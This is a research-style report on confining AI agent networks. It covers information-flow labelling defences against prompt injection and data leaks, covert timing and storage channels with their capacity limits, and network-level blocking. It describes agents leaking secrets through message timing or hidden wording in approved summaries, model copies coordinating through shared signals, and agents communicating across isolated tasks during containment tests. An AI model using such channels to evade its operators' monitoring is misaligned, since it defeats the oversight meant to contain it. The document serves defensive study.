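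In FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, code around each tool labels its results. If a result has a stricter label than the model's context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the data to another tool without reading it. It can also use a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the data, and the summary inherits the label.

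Before each tool call, FIDES checks two rules. Untrusted data may not influence a decision that an action with serious consequences depends on, and data may go only to its listed readers. In the example, agent A could have the plan summarised without reading it, but FIDES would still refuse to send the summary to B.

In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of its tasks across AgentDojo's four settings, and FIDES completed 50%. An ordinary agent with the same checks but no variables completed 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks. The reasoning model o1 used the variables better than GPT-4o did.

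The security result may slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but an operator has to choose the labels without knowing which fields attacks will use.

#### CaMeL and its multi-agent version

CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how a second model without tools processes the untrusted data. It also describes how an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. Text planted in the untrusted data can change the program's values but can't add steps.

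This protection can fail when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a team in which one agent read a database, another sent notifications and a third coordinated them. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator included in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Each agent was running CaMeL correctly, but the text lost its "untrusted" label when it passed from one agent to the next.

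Multi-CaMeL gives each request two parts. One contains trusted instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other contains data, which keeps its labels and is hidden from the receiving agent's planning model.

Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement was in older models. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, although stronger attacks might have.

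On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing data that would have changed it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off all confidentiality rules, so their results concern hijacking, not leaks. Hijacking is still relevant to coordination. If agents could read one another's notes only as data, a note couldn't add a new action to the reader's plan, though it could influence which planned actions the reader took. However, multi-CaMeL covers only teams in which each agent takes requests from a single parent, so its guarantee doesn't extend to agents that communicate as equals or through shared storage,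 as OpenAI's did.

#### SPA

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) deals with one kind of storage, an agent's memory between tasks. An agent might save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, when nothing in its current conversation shows that the account number came from an untrusted email. SPA saves each result with its label and restores the label when the agent uses the result again. A package store could likewise save a label with each file that agents leave in it, and refuse to give the file to anyone who isn't on that file's list of readers.

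For each request, SPA's planning model writes a complete plan, and a checker works out the labels for every step before anything runs. The checker also accounts for indirect flows, so a step that runs only if a secret condition holds is labeled secret too. If any tool call in the plan breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan.

SPA's label checks stopped few additional attacks and greatly reduced task completion. Without them, SPA's other protections limited successful attacks on AgentDojo to 4 out of 949. The checks stopped those four, but task completion without attacks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the checker rejected about 53% of runs. In a version with several requests per task, the checks reduced attack success from 0.3% to 0.2% and completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. The remaining successful attacks in that version seem to be scoring errors, since the checker had rejected the plans.

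These attacks were a weak test of the labels, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, and the model, GPT-5.4 nano, was small. But much of the lost work was unavoidable under the rules. For example, a strict rule against acting on untrusted data forbids paying an invoice, because somebody else supplied the account number.

#### APPA

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover blocked work. Its main checks can run in a gateway between an agent and its tools, which makes it the closest of the four to a network-level control. Everything the agent reads must pass through the gateway, or the gateway would calculate the wrong label.

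APPA checks each tool call twice. Before the call, it computes the label the agent would have afterwards. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, because a check based only on what the agent had already read would allow the email. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before it reaches the model.

When APPA blocks a call, it lists permitted ways to continue, such as asking for approval. The agent can also start a temporary copy of itself to read risky material. The copy can return an answer in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and APPA then discards the rest of the copy's conversation. This requires control over the model's context, which a tool gateway alone doesn't have.

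Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test runs. On a benchmark of office workflows, APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks, depending on the model. Unprotected versions completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of their runs. Task completion with one model fell to 35.0% without the suggested ways to continue, and to 56.5% without the temporary copies.

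The operator's rules for these workflows specified details such as the exact recipients and the required order of steps, and the office benchmark repeats only 20 task designs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how APPA would handle work that its rules didn't anticipate. On the other benchmark, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks.

The table brings together the main results. The benchmarks and models differ, so the rows don't rank the systems.

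| System | Successful attacks, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 points lower |
| SPA, single requests | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| APPA, office workflows | 30–39.5% → 0% | 90–92.5% → 88–90% |

"Before" means without CaMeL in the CaMeL rows, without label checks in SPA's row, and without protection in the others.

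### How labels spread

Under these rules, labels can only get stricter. An agent that reads one secret document treats everything it writes afterwards as secret, and so does every agent that reads its messages. This is called label creep, and it can continue until the rules block most useful work.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates, without language models, how the connections between agents affect label creep. Each simulated task consisted of tool calls divided among the agents, and some calls needed the results of others. Certain calls introduced a secret label, which spread to any agent that received or relayed the data. Agents kept every label they acquired, and nobody could remove one.

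The study compared a fully connected network, a ring, a star with a coordinator at the centre, a two-branch hierarchy and five random networks. It also included an ideal network for each task, with direct links only between agents that needed each other's results. It measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one. *Excess loss* was the part that the ideal network would have avoided.

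The table below shows the excess losses with five working agents and 20 tool calls, four of which introduced secrets. The last column shows how many links each arrangement would need for 20 working agents.

| Arrangement | Excess loss | Links for 20 working agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | About 0 points | 190 |
| Ring | About 3 points | 20 |
| Hierarchy | About 4 points | 22 |
| Star | About 5 points | 20 |

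The star did worst because its coordinator relays everything. If agent A sends agent C a secret through the coordinator, the coordinator's label becomes secret. When it later relays a harmless message from B to D, that message is also labelled secret, which restricts D. If A could send the secret directly to C, it would not affect B or D.

Denser networks, those with a larger share of their possible links, tended to lose less usefulness. The rank correlation between density and lost usefulness was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always lost less. This result comes from only nine networks, and real losses could be smaller because operators would not block every tool call that runs under a secret label.

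Direct links reduce label creep, but each one is another route to monitor. With 20 agents, the operator would have to watch 190 links in a fully connected network but only 20 in a ring. Software may be able to check 190 links almost as easily as 20. The bigger problem may be that once every agent is allowed to contact every other, a connection between two agents no longer suggests that anything is wrong.

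Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random network as a compromise, since one type would have about 70% fewer links on average than a fully connected network. But they kept only random networks in which every agent could reach every other, and the five-agent example they tested had seven of the ten possible links, or 30% fewer.

The ideal network looks more promising, because it used only the links the task required and performed as well as the fully connected one. An operator would have to know those links in advance, which is realistic for routine work but not for open-ended research. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the loss of usefulness in every arrangement. But even the ideal network lost some usefulness, so a practical system also needs a way to relax labels.

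### Who may relax a label?

*Declassification* is the authorised release of data that its label would otherwise restrict. In the example, a manager might decide that agent B may know how many jobs will be cut, but not whose. The equivalent for trust is *endorsement*, which allows untrusted data to influence a protected decision, perhaps after someone has checked an account number.

An agent that could approve its own releases could ignore the labels, so approval should come from elsewhere, most obviously from the data's owner. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe FLOWSEAL, which stops an outgoing message if it may contain someone's private records. The owner can consent to sharing particular records with a particular recipient. Without that consent, a separate model compares the message with the records and outputs only "safe" or "blocked".

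In one test, attackers disguised requests for private information as joint work on a document. FLOWSEAL reduced the share of sensitive items that leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues prove that, in their model of the system, private records can reach an unauthorised outsider only if the checker wrongly classifies a message as safe. They also assume that the agent itself is honest. An agent trying to pass on secrets would be a harder test, because it could choose its words to mislead the checker.

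APPA lets the operator choose a person, a fixed rule or another model as the approver, and limit what each approver may approve. An approval covers one exact tool call and leaves the label unchanged, so sending the same data again requires a new approval. The operator can also register a program that removes names or other secrets and gives the cleaned version a less restrictive label.

Human approval quickly becomes time-consuming as the number of agents grows. At 12 reviews an hour, approving one release for each of 10,000 agents would take more than 800 hours, and approvers could tire just as security analysts do.

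FIDES can limit how much information a release contains. For example, a model might be allowed to answer the question "Does this email ask for a meeting?" with only yes or no, which reveals at most one bit. The operator could allow such answers without reviewing each one. However, Zhou and Zhang point out that a short answer can still have large effects. If the question is whether a confidential draft may leave the company, a one-bit answer can release the whole document. The source of the answer therefore needs the authority to make that decision, even if it can answer only yes or no.

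### What labels leave open

Labels work only inside the system that enforces them. A public wiki won't enforce a label's list of permitted readers, so the operator has to treat anything sent there as visible to everyone. The same applies to page requests. Costa and colleagues note that even a web search can have public effects, such as changing a site's visitor statistics. Strict rules would therefore stop an agent from browsing the web once it had read something confidential, while looser rules could let it leak information through its choice of pages.

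The operator also has to label the right data. Most of the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged were about their test, and a rule protecting company secrets might have let them through. To isolate the agents, OpenAI would have had to label each agent's work as readable by that agent alone. This rule would also have applied to package requests, because agents could see which files others had fetched from the package store. OpenAI would then have had to declassify those requests, hide them from other agents or give each agent its own store.

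Permitted messages are harder to control. If A and C may both read the plan for job cuts, the rule lets A send C anything based on it, including a proposal to misuse it. Labels record where data came from and who may have it, but not what the agents intend to do with it. An approved release can also contain more than the approver notices. Agent A might hide a signal to B in the wording of a harmless summary, and once the summary was approved, its label would permit the transfer.

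A system can leak information even when it refuses an action. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a finding that the original CaMeL did this by retrying after a rule blocked it, because the pattern of failures depended on protected data. They still consider the wider problem of confining agents unsolved, even though Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry.

The formal guarantees of FIDES and APPA do not cover timing, and those of FIDES also exclude the length of network packets. Agent A could send B an approved message immediately or a minute later, depending on what the plan for job cuts contained. Every label would be correct and every check would pass, but B would learn one bit about the plan. The channel's capacity would determine how quickly A could leak more bits this way.

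## How much can leak through covert channels, and can the leak be bounded?

A covert channel's capacity limits how quickly an agent could leak a confidential plan. Information theory gives this limit exactly for some simple channels. Operators can lower the capacity, though this usually hinders legitimate work somewhat.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) introduced the term "covert channel" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The paper describes a customer who lets someone else's program process confidential data. The customer can restrict which files the program may open, but the program might still pass the data to the program's owner. The customer would have faulty results as evidence if the program did its work badly, but would generally see no sign of a leak.

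Lampson sorted leaks into three groups. The program can store data where its owner can read it later. It can misuse a legitimate message, such as the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. Or it can use something that nobody designed to carry information, such as its effect on the computer's speed. Lampson called only the last group covert channels, but the term now also includes storage channels.

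Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguish storage channels, in which the receiver gets different responses after the same delay, from timing channels, in which it gets the same response after different delays. Two agents have a storage channel if one can ask for a file name and learn that the other has taken it. They have a timing channel if the answer is always the same but takes longer when the other agent is busy.

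Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. This would leave an agent with no tools. A looser rule lets the confined program call programs that the customer trusts not to leak, and any others that are also confined. OpenAI's package store met neither condition, because it kept what agents wrote and showed it to other agents.

Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what outsiders can observe through bills and covert channels. The operating system would then make the program's behaviour match that decision, slowing the program down if necessary. Lampson warned that this might take a lot of resources, and added that a customer willing to accept some leakage could use fewer by limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead.

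A 1975 reply by Lipner, summarised in a Purdue University lecture, reached a similar conclusion. Lipner thought that operators could close storage channels and stop the misuse of bills with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the remaining channels would reduce performance unreasonably. One possible remedy was to give each program a private clock that depended only on its own activity. But users can also tell the time from outside the system. An agent with a network connection can too, since web servers routinely include the time in their responses.

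Agents can also affect one another without sending packets, for example when they share a processor. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that agents testing the company's containment had communicated between isolated tasks.

### How slow is slow enough?

The Orange Book is the usual name for the criteria that the US Department of Defense published in 1985 for computers that hold classified information. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies a channel as "high" if it can carry more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should also be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

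The table shows how long three kinds of data would take to leak at these rates.

| Data | 100 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 1 bit in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit encryption key | 1.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 200-byte note | 16 seconds | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 10-megabyte file | 9 days | 2.5 years | 25 years |

A limit of 1 bit per second protects large files well but hardly protects keys. The guideline presents its thresholds as a compromise, on the grounds that any system handling several levels of secrecy has some slow covert channels built deep into its design, and that reducing their capacity could be costly or slow the system for legitimate users.

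### The capacity of a noiseless timing channel

Suppose a server keeps sending agent B the same reply, and agent A chooses the delay before each one, either one second or two seconds. Nothing else affects the delay, so the channel has no noise. How much can A tell B?

Let *N*(*T*) be the number of different sequences of delays that last exactly *T* seconds. Every sequence ends with either a one-second or a two-second delay, so

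*N*(*T*) = *N*(*T* − 1) + *N*(*T* − 2)

There is one possible sequence lasting one second and two lasting two seconds. The counts continue 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 89 for ten seconds. Picking one of 89 sequences conveys log₂ 89, or about 6.5 bits, which is 0.65 bits per second.

Over longer periods, *N*(*T*) grows by a nearly constant factor *x* each second. Replacing *N*(*T*) with *x*^*T* gives *x*^*T* = *x*^(*T* − 1) + *x*^(*T* − 2), and dividing by *x*^*T* gives

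*x*^(−1) + *x*^(−2) = 1

The largest solution is *x* ≈ 1.618, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible messages by about 1.618. The channel's capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or about 0.694 bits per second.

The same argument works for any set of delays *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. The capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* is the largest root of

Σ *x*^(−*t*ᵢ) = 1

An operator can use this formula to compare defences. Making both delays ten times as long would cut the capacity to a tenth. Making every reply take two seconds would reduce the capacity to zero, since B could no longer tell the replies apart. It would also raise the average wait from 1.5 seconds to 2, if the two delays had been equally common.

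Finer timing helps A much more than a wider choice of delays. If the delay can be any whole number of seconds, the formula gives *x* = 2, or exactly 1 bit per second. If it can be any whole number of milliseconds, the limit is 1,000 bits per second. A gateway that released at most one message per second, and only on whole seconds, would reduce this to 1 bit per second. Messages would wait half a second on average, or longer if several arrived at once.

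### Sending information through a queue

Real networks add noise to the timing, because packets have to wait for one another. In a conference paper, *Bits through queues* (1994), Anantharam and Verdú studied a queue that handles one packet at a time. They showed that if each packet holds one bit and the queue handles *μ* packets per second, it can carry more than *μ* bits per second, because the timing of the packets carries information in addition to their contents. A filter that reads every packet can therefore still miss part of the message.

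Their later journal article, *Bits through queues* (1996), gives the capacity of the timing alone. In the best-known case, the time the server spends on each packet is exponentially distributed, which means that the time already spent says nothing about how much longer the packet will take. If packets arrive at an average rate of *λ* per second, their timing can carry at most

*λ* ln(*μ*/*λ*) nats per second

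The rate is highest at *λ* = *μ*/*e*, where the formula gives *μ*/*e* nats per second, or about 0.53*μ* bits per second (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It is lower when there are very few packets, because there is little timing to vary, and when *λ* is close to *μ*, because the queue is nearly always busy and scrambles the pattern.

A queue that handles 10 packets per second can therefore carry up to 5.3 bits per second through timing. To get below the Orange Book's 1 bit per second, an operator would have to slow it to about 1.9 packets per second. Loading even a simple web page can take dozens of packets, so few agents could work at that speed.

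Slowing the queue doesn't guarantee this limit either. Anantharam and Verdú found that exponential service gives the lowest capacity of any service pattern with the same average speed, so an operator that wants to rely on the *μ*/*e* limit has to make the service times random and exponentially distributed. A server that took exactly a tenth of a second over each packet would add no noise to well-spaced packets, and only the precision of the agents' clocks would limit the leak. The *μ*/*e* limit still holds if the receiver can send feedback to the sender, so the operator doesn't have to block replies.

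Adding delay lowers the rate at which a sender can leak information through packet timing, but no finite delay lowers it to zero. In *Robust decoding for timing channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú considered a server that deliberately disrupts the timing by holding packets for longer. If the server normally takes a tenth of a second on average and adds another tenth, their formula shows that a sender can still achieve about 2.7 bits per second. Doubling the total average delay halves the rate that they can guarantee for the sender.

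Packets on a real network usually pass through several queues, and sometimes through parallel ones. Sundaresan and Verdú's *Capacity of queues via point-process channels* gives bounds for some of these arrangements but leaves their exact capacities unsolved. An operator may not need the exact figures, because a later queue can't restore timing information that an earlier one has destroyed. A limit at one gateway therefore applies to all traffic that has to pass through it, but not to agents that have another route.

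### The Pump

Moskowitz and Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed a device called the Pump for a common case in which information may flow in only one direction. Suppose agent B may send documents to agent A, which holds the confidential plan, but A may not send anything back. B still needs an acknowledgement for each document, because without one it can't tell whether the document arrived, and it might send the next one before A is ready. But if A sends the acknowledgements, it can signal to B by choosing when to send them.

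The Pump sits between the two agents:

1. B sends a document to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer.
2. The Pump itself sends B the acknowledgement, after a partly random delay.
3. The Pump delivers the document to A and deletes its copy once A has acknowledged it.

The Pump bases the random delay on a moving average of how long A takes to acknowledge documents. If A slows down, the acknowledgements B receives slow down too, so the buffer shouldn't overflow. However, B sees only the effect on the average. For example, if the Pump averaged A's last 50 response times and A delayed one response by a second, the average would change by only 0.02 seconds, which the added randomness would usually hide.

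B could still notice if A stayed slow for a long time, so some information gets through. For this reason, Moskowitz and Kang call the Pump "quasi-secure". They say it doesn't reduce performance when the two sides work at about the same speed, and that it makes even very short messages hard to send quickly. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), a group that included both designers, describe it as a standard way to reduce such leaks.

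A cruder use of noise can disrupt a system far more. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which a low-clearance user can update a record only if every higher-clearance user who holds a copy accepts the change. The low-clearance user learns whether the update succeeded, so a high-clearance user can leak information by accepting or rejecting it. The system can add noise to this signal by making high-clearance users reject updates at random.

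The table applies their formulas to a system with 15 users. The middle column shows the most that one high-clearance user could leak per attempted update. The last column shows how many attempts an honest update would need.

| Chance that each user rejects at random | Leak per attempt | Attempts per successful update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 bits | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
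| 20% | 0.03 bits | 28 |

The Pump avoids much of this drawback because its noise affects only the timing of acknowledgements, not whether the work succeeds. But it works only if one direction of communication is known to be forbidden. If A and B may message each other, they can communicate much more easily through those messages than through the timing of acknowledgements.

### Communicating without being noticed

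A channel's capacity is how much can pass through it, whether or not anyone notices. An agent trying to avoid detection may have to send much less. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) calculates how much less for radio signals in random background noise.

In their model, Alice transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens and tries to decide whether she is transmitting at all. Willie's false-positive rate is *α*, and the chance that he misses a real transmission is *β*. If he guessed blindly, *α* + *β* would be 1. Alice counts as hidden if she can keep

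*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − *ε*

for some small *ε* that she chooses. Since Willie's recall is 1 − *β*, this means that his recall can exceed his false-positive rate by at most *ε*. If *ε* is 0.1 and Willie accepts false alarms 1% of the time, he will catch Alice at most 11% of the time.

Under the *square-root law*, Alice can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √*n* when she uses the channel *n* times. If she tries to send more than this as *n* grows, Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob will fail to decode the message. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that Willie can add up the energy he has received, but the random variation in that total also grows in proportion to √*n*. Alice can hide a signal only if it is small compared with this variation.

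Her average rate therefore falls towards zero the longer she transmits, but the total keeps growing. If she transmits for four times as long, she can send twice as many bits undetected. Bash and colleagues point out that this can still be a significant amount of information.

### The packet version

*Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to computer networks. In its first scenario, Alice adds her own packets to someone else's traffic. Willie can see when packets pass but can't read them or check who sent them. He knows the average rate of the legitimate traffic, whose packets arrive independently at random (a Poisson process).

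Willie's best test is to count packets. If he expects a million, the count typically varies by about 1,000 either way, so he would notice an extra 5,000 but not an extra 100. Soltani and colleagues show that Alice can add an average of *ε*√(2*M*) packets and stay hidden, where *M* is the expected number of legitimate packets. The table uses *ε* = 0.1.

| Legitimate packets | Packets Alice can hide | Share of legitimate traffic |
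|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.14% |
| 1 million | 141 | 0.014% |
| 100 million | 1,414 | 0.0014% |

These shares are small, but 141 packets of 1,400 bytes each could hold almost a thousand 200-byte notes.

An operator that controls its own network is better placed than Willie because it knows which machine sent each packet and can reject any that shouldn't be there. Soltani and colleagues' second scenario is closer to the operator's situation. Willie can verify every packet, so Alice can't add any and can only change the timing of existing ones. Bob sees the packets after they have passed through a queue with exponentially distributed service times.

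Here, the number of bits Alice can hide grows in proportion to the number of packets instead of its square root, so her rate doesn't fall towards zero. *Covert Bits Through Queues* (2016) also found that a sender could keep up a steady undetectable rate through two kinds of queue. Both results require Alice and Bob to share a secret in advance, but they show that the square-root law isn't a general limit on hidden communication. An operator therefore can't assume that agents must communicate more slowly the longer they want to stay hidden.

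It is unclear whether agents would have such a secret. Copies of the same model might independently settle on the same signals because they had the same training. But an operator that runs the model can study it too, so those signals might not stay secret for long. Agents could also agree on a secret while they can still communicate, then keep using it after the operator separates them.

Traffic from real agents also doesn't look like a Poisson process. It comes in bursts, and its volume depends on the work. If the daily packet count normally varied by 5%, a warden that only counted packets wouldn't notice 5,000 extra in a million, though they would be obvious in Soltani and colleagues' model. But a warden that knew an agent's usual sequence of requests might notice changes that a count would miss.

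Even where the square-root law applies, it describes how the limit grows, and *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels* (2023) notes that this doesn't fully account for messages of finite length. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) studies wardens with extra information, and *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) studies covert use of queues.

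### A short message can be enough

Capacity is an average over a very long time, so it can be a poor guide to the danger of a short message. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The first *n* bits take 2^*n* − 1 units, so the average rate falls towards zero as *n* grows. The capacity is therefore zero, yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 units.

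If one unit is a millisecond, 20 bits would take about 17 minutes and 40 bits about 35 years. The channel would be useless for leaking a large file, but an agent could use it to tell another agent which of a million files to open, since that takes only 20 bits.

Moskowitz and Kang propose a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The operator decides how many leaked bits it can tolerate, in how much time and with what accuracy. For an encryption key, the limit might be a few bits over the key's lifetime. If the key is valid for only an hour, a channel that needs a day to leak it does little harm. Replacing keys often can therefore help even if the channel stays open.

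The criterion is harder to apply to coordination, because the value of a message depends on what the receiver already knows. Two agents that share a plan might need only one bit to start it, and copies of one model may understand a very short hint that would mean little to anyone else. No practical limit on capacity would reliably block such short messages, although agents that have to work out a plan from scratch would need to exchange far more.

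### Many agents, many channels

The Orange Book applies its thresholds to each channel, but an operator with thousands of agents also has to consider the total. The July 2026 message board is a convenient test. Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files there. Suppose each agent had instead had a covert channel that ran at 1 bit per second, which the guideline would usually accept, for five days:

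1,200 agents × 432,000 seconds × 1 bit per second ≈ 518 million bits

If all 70,000 items had been 200-byte messages, they would have totaled 112 million bits. The 1,200 slow channels could have carried that much in about 26 hours, and more than four times as much in five days. Even at one bit every ten seconds, they could have carried almost half of the 112 million bits in five days.

This calculation assumes a message length and ignores large files. The board held around 6,000 files, and one sender would have needed two and a half years to send a single 10-megabyte file at 1 bit per second. The calculation also ignores limits on how fast agents can receive data. An agent receiving 1 bit per second would get 432,000 bits in five days, enough for 270 of the 70,000 messages. On the real board, any agent could read whatever the others had posted. With slow covert channels, the agents could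 still have shared answers and instructions, but no single agent could have followed the whole discussion.

An operator could instead set a limit for the whole group. If 1,200 agents shared a limit of 1 bit per second, each would get only 1/1,200 of a bit per second. According to the queue formula, an agent could then send only about one packet every ten minutes, which would make almost any network task impossible.

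Less drastically, a gateway could release requests once a minute, with at most one per agent. The timing could then reveal at most one bit per agent per minute. For all 1,200 agents, that is 8.6 million bits in five days, or about 8% of the assumed volume of messages. A task that needed 40 sequential requests would take around 40 minutes, which might be acceptable for some overnight work.

However, a request reveals more than its timing if other agents can find out what it asked for. Choosing one of a million packages can convey about 20 bits, while sending or not sending a request in a given minute conveys at most one. If agents can see which packages others have fetched from the store, slowing the requests leaves most of this channel open. An operator would therefore do better to give the agents separate stores, or hide their activity from one another, before putting much effort into controlling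 delays.

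## Could such controls work across the open internet?

Separate stores and slower gateways work only if one operator controls both the agents and the services they share. On the open internet, agents belong to many owners. Two agents that exchange messages may use different models, run on different clouds and meet on a website whose owner doesn't know either operator. AI companies, cloud providers, content-delivery networks, internet providers and states could all interfere with the exchange, but each controls only part of the route.

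### How far each party can reach

| Party | What it can block | What it can't reach | Why it might act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its own agents, and customers' access to its models | Agents that use other companies' models or downloaded ones | Reputation, lawsuits, its own terms of use |
| Cloud provider | Machines it rents out, and whole accounts | Agents on other clouds, laptops or private servers | Complaints about abuse, legal orders |
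| Content-delivery network | Visits to the websites it serves | Other websites, and direct connections between agents | Website owners pay it to |
| Internet provider | Addresses and readable site names, for its own customers | Other providers' customers, and traffic inside a data centre | Laws that require it to block certain sites |
| State | Anything that companies under its laws can block | Companies and machines abroad | Security, crime, political control |

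An AI company can act most precisely, because it can read what its models write and stop one agent without affecting anyone else. A cloud provider can stop any agent on its machines, whichever model the agent uses. Microsoft, for example, could have cut off the source of nearly all the edits on the German wiki. But it would first have had to learn about the edits, and closing a customer's account also stops everything else the customer runs there.

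The companies' incentives differ too. AI companies and cloud providers earn money from the people who run agents, so they lose revenue if they cut off a customer on weak evidence. Content-delivery networks earn much of their revenue from websites, many of which want fewer automated visitors.

*Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) explains that many countries already keep central lists of domains or pages that internet providers are legally required to block, and penalize providers that don't. A government could add an agents' message board to its list, but somebody would have to find the board first. Blocking all the sites where volunteers found likely agent activity in 2026 would also have cut off the sites' human visitors.

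### China's attempt to block by inference

An internet provider that doesn't know which sites to block could try to recognise unwanted traffic by its appearance. The largest measured case is China's national firewall, the Great Firewall.

In November 2021, China's Great Firewall began blocking fully encrypted traffic, which some tools for getting past censorship produce. This traffic is encrypted from the first byte, so it looks random, whereas an ordinary encrypted web connection starts with some readable data that shows what kind of connection it is. Wu, Sippe and colleagues sent test data between machines in China and the United States to work out how the firewall recognised this traffic (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, 2023).

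They found that the firewall identified its target traffic by elimination rather than by a definition. It checked the client's first data packet for signs of ordinary use, such as readable text or the opening of a common web protocol. It also checked whether the packet had clearly unequal numbers of ones and zeros, since encrypted data has about the same number of each. It let the connection through if it found any of these signs and treated everything else as suspect.

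To estimate false alarms, Wu and colleagues ran the same rules on copies of 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules would have blocked about 9.7 million, or 0.6%. Most were probably false alarms, because people at an American university have little need for such tools. Many of the flagged connections also began with the same few bytes, which random-looking traffic would rarely do.

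The firewall reduced this damage by applying the rules narrowly. Wu and colleagues tested 5.5 million addresses outside China and found that the firewall left 98% of them alone. The others mostly belonged to companies that rent out servers, which people often use as proxies (machines that pass on someone else's traffic). Even for these addresses, it blocked only about 26% of suspect connections, apparently at random. For three minutes after each block, it refused further connections from the same client to the same port on that server.

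If ordinary traffic were spread evenly across all addresses, these two limits would cut the share of connections blocked from 0.6% to about 0.003%, not counting the three-minute refusals. The real figure depends on how much ordinary traffic goes to rented servers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the narrow scope was a response to the base-rate problem, since proxy connections are rare.

Copying this approach for agents would be difficult because the firewall exempted ordinary encrypted web traffic, which is what most agents produce. A filter could target only cloud providers' addresses, but a lot of harmless automation also runs there.

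Random blocking is also much better at disrupting a proxy than at stopping a short message. A person who uses a proxy all day opens many connections, and the chance that ten in a row get through is under 5%. An agent may need only one connection to deliver a short message, and that connection would get through about 74% of the time.

### What has changed since 2023

The firewall no longer blocks traffic in this way. According to Wu's slides for a later talk with the same title, the blocking stopped on 15 March 2023. It had started two days before a major Communist Party meeting and ended two days after the parliamentary session that reappointed Xi Jinping as president. Wu suggests that political events influence the timing of such measures.

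Since April 2024, the firewall has also blocked some sites that use QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic. QUIC encrypts its opening packets, but anyone who intercepts them can work out the key. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* reports that the firewall decrypts these packets on a large scale and blocks connections to particular domains. The decryption takes so much computing that the blocking becomes less effective even under moderate traffic. The study also found that an attacker could misuse the system to block other people's traffic.

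In September 2025, someone leaked more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes filtering equipment. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) used the leaked code to build a working copy of the company's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway. They found that the copy shares quirks with parts of China's national firewall. Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* adds that the researchers considered the code fragile. In one case, an update to the gateway's database of apps made a core component restart.

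Geedge has also built provincial filtering systems, separate from the national firewall, in Xinjiang, Jiangsu, Fujian and elsewhere, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*.

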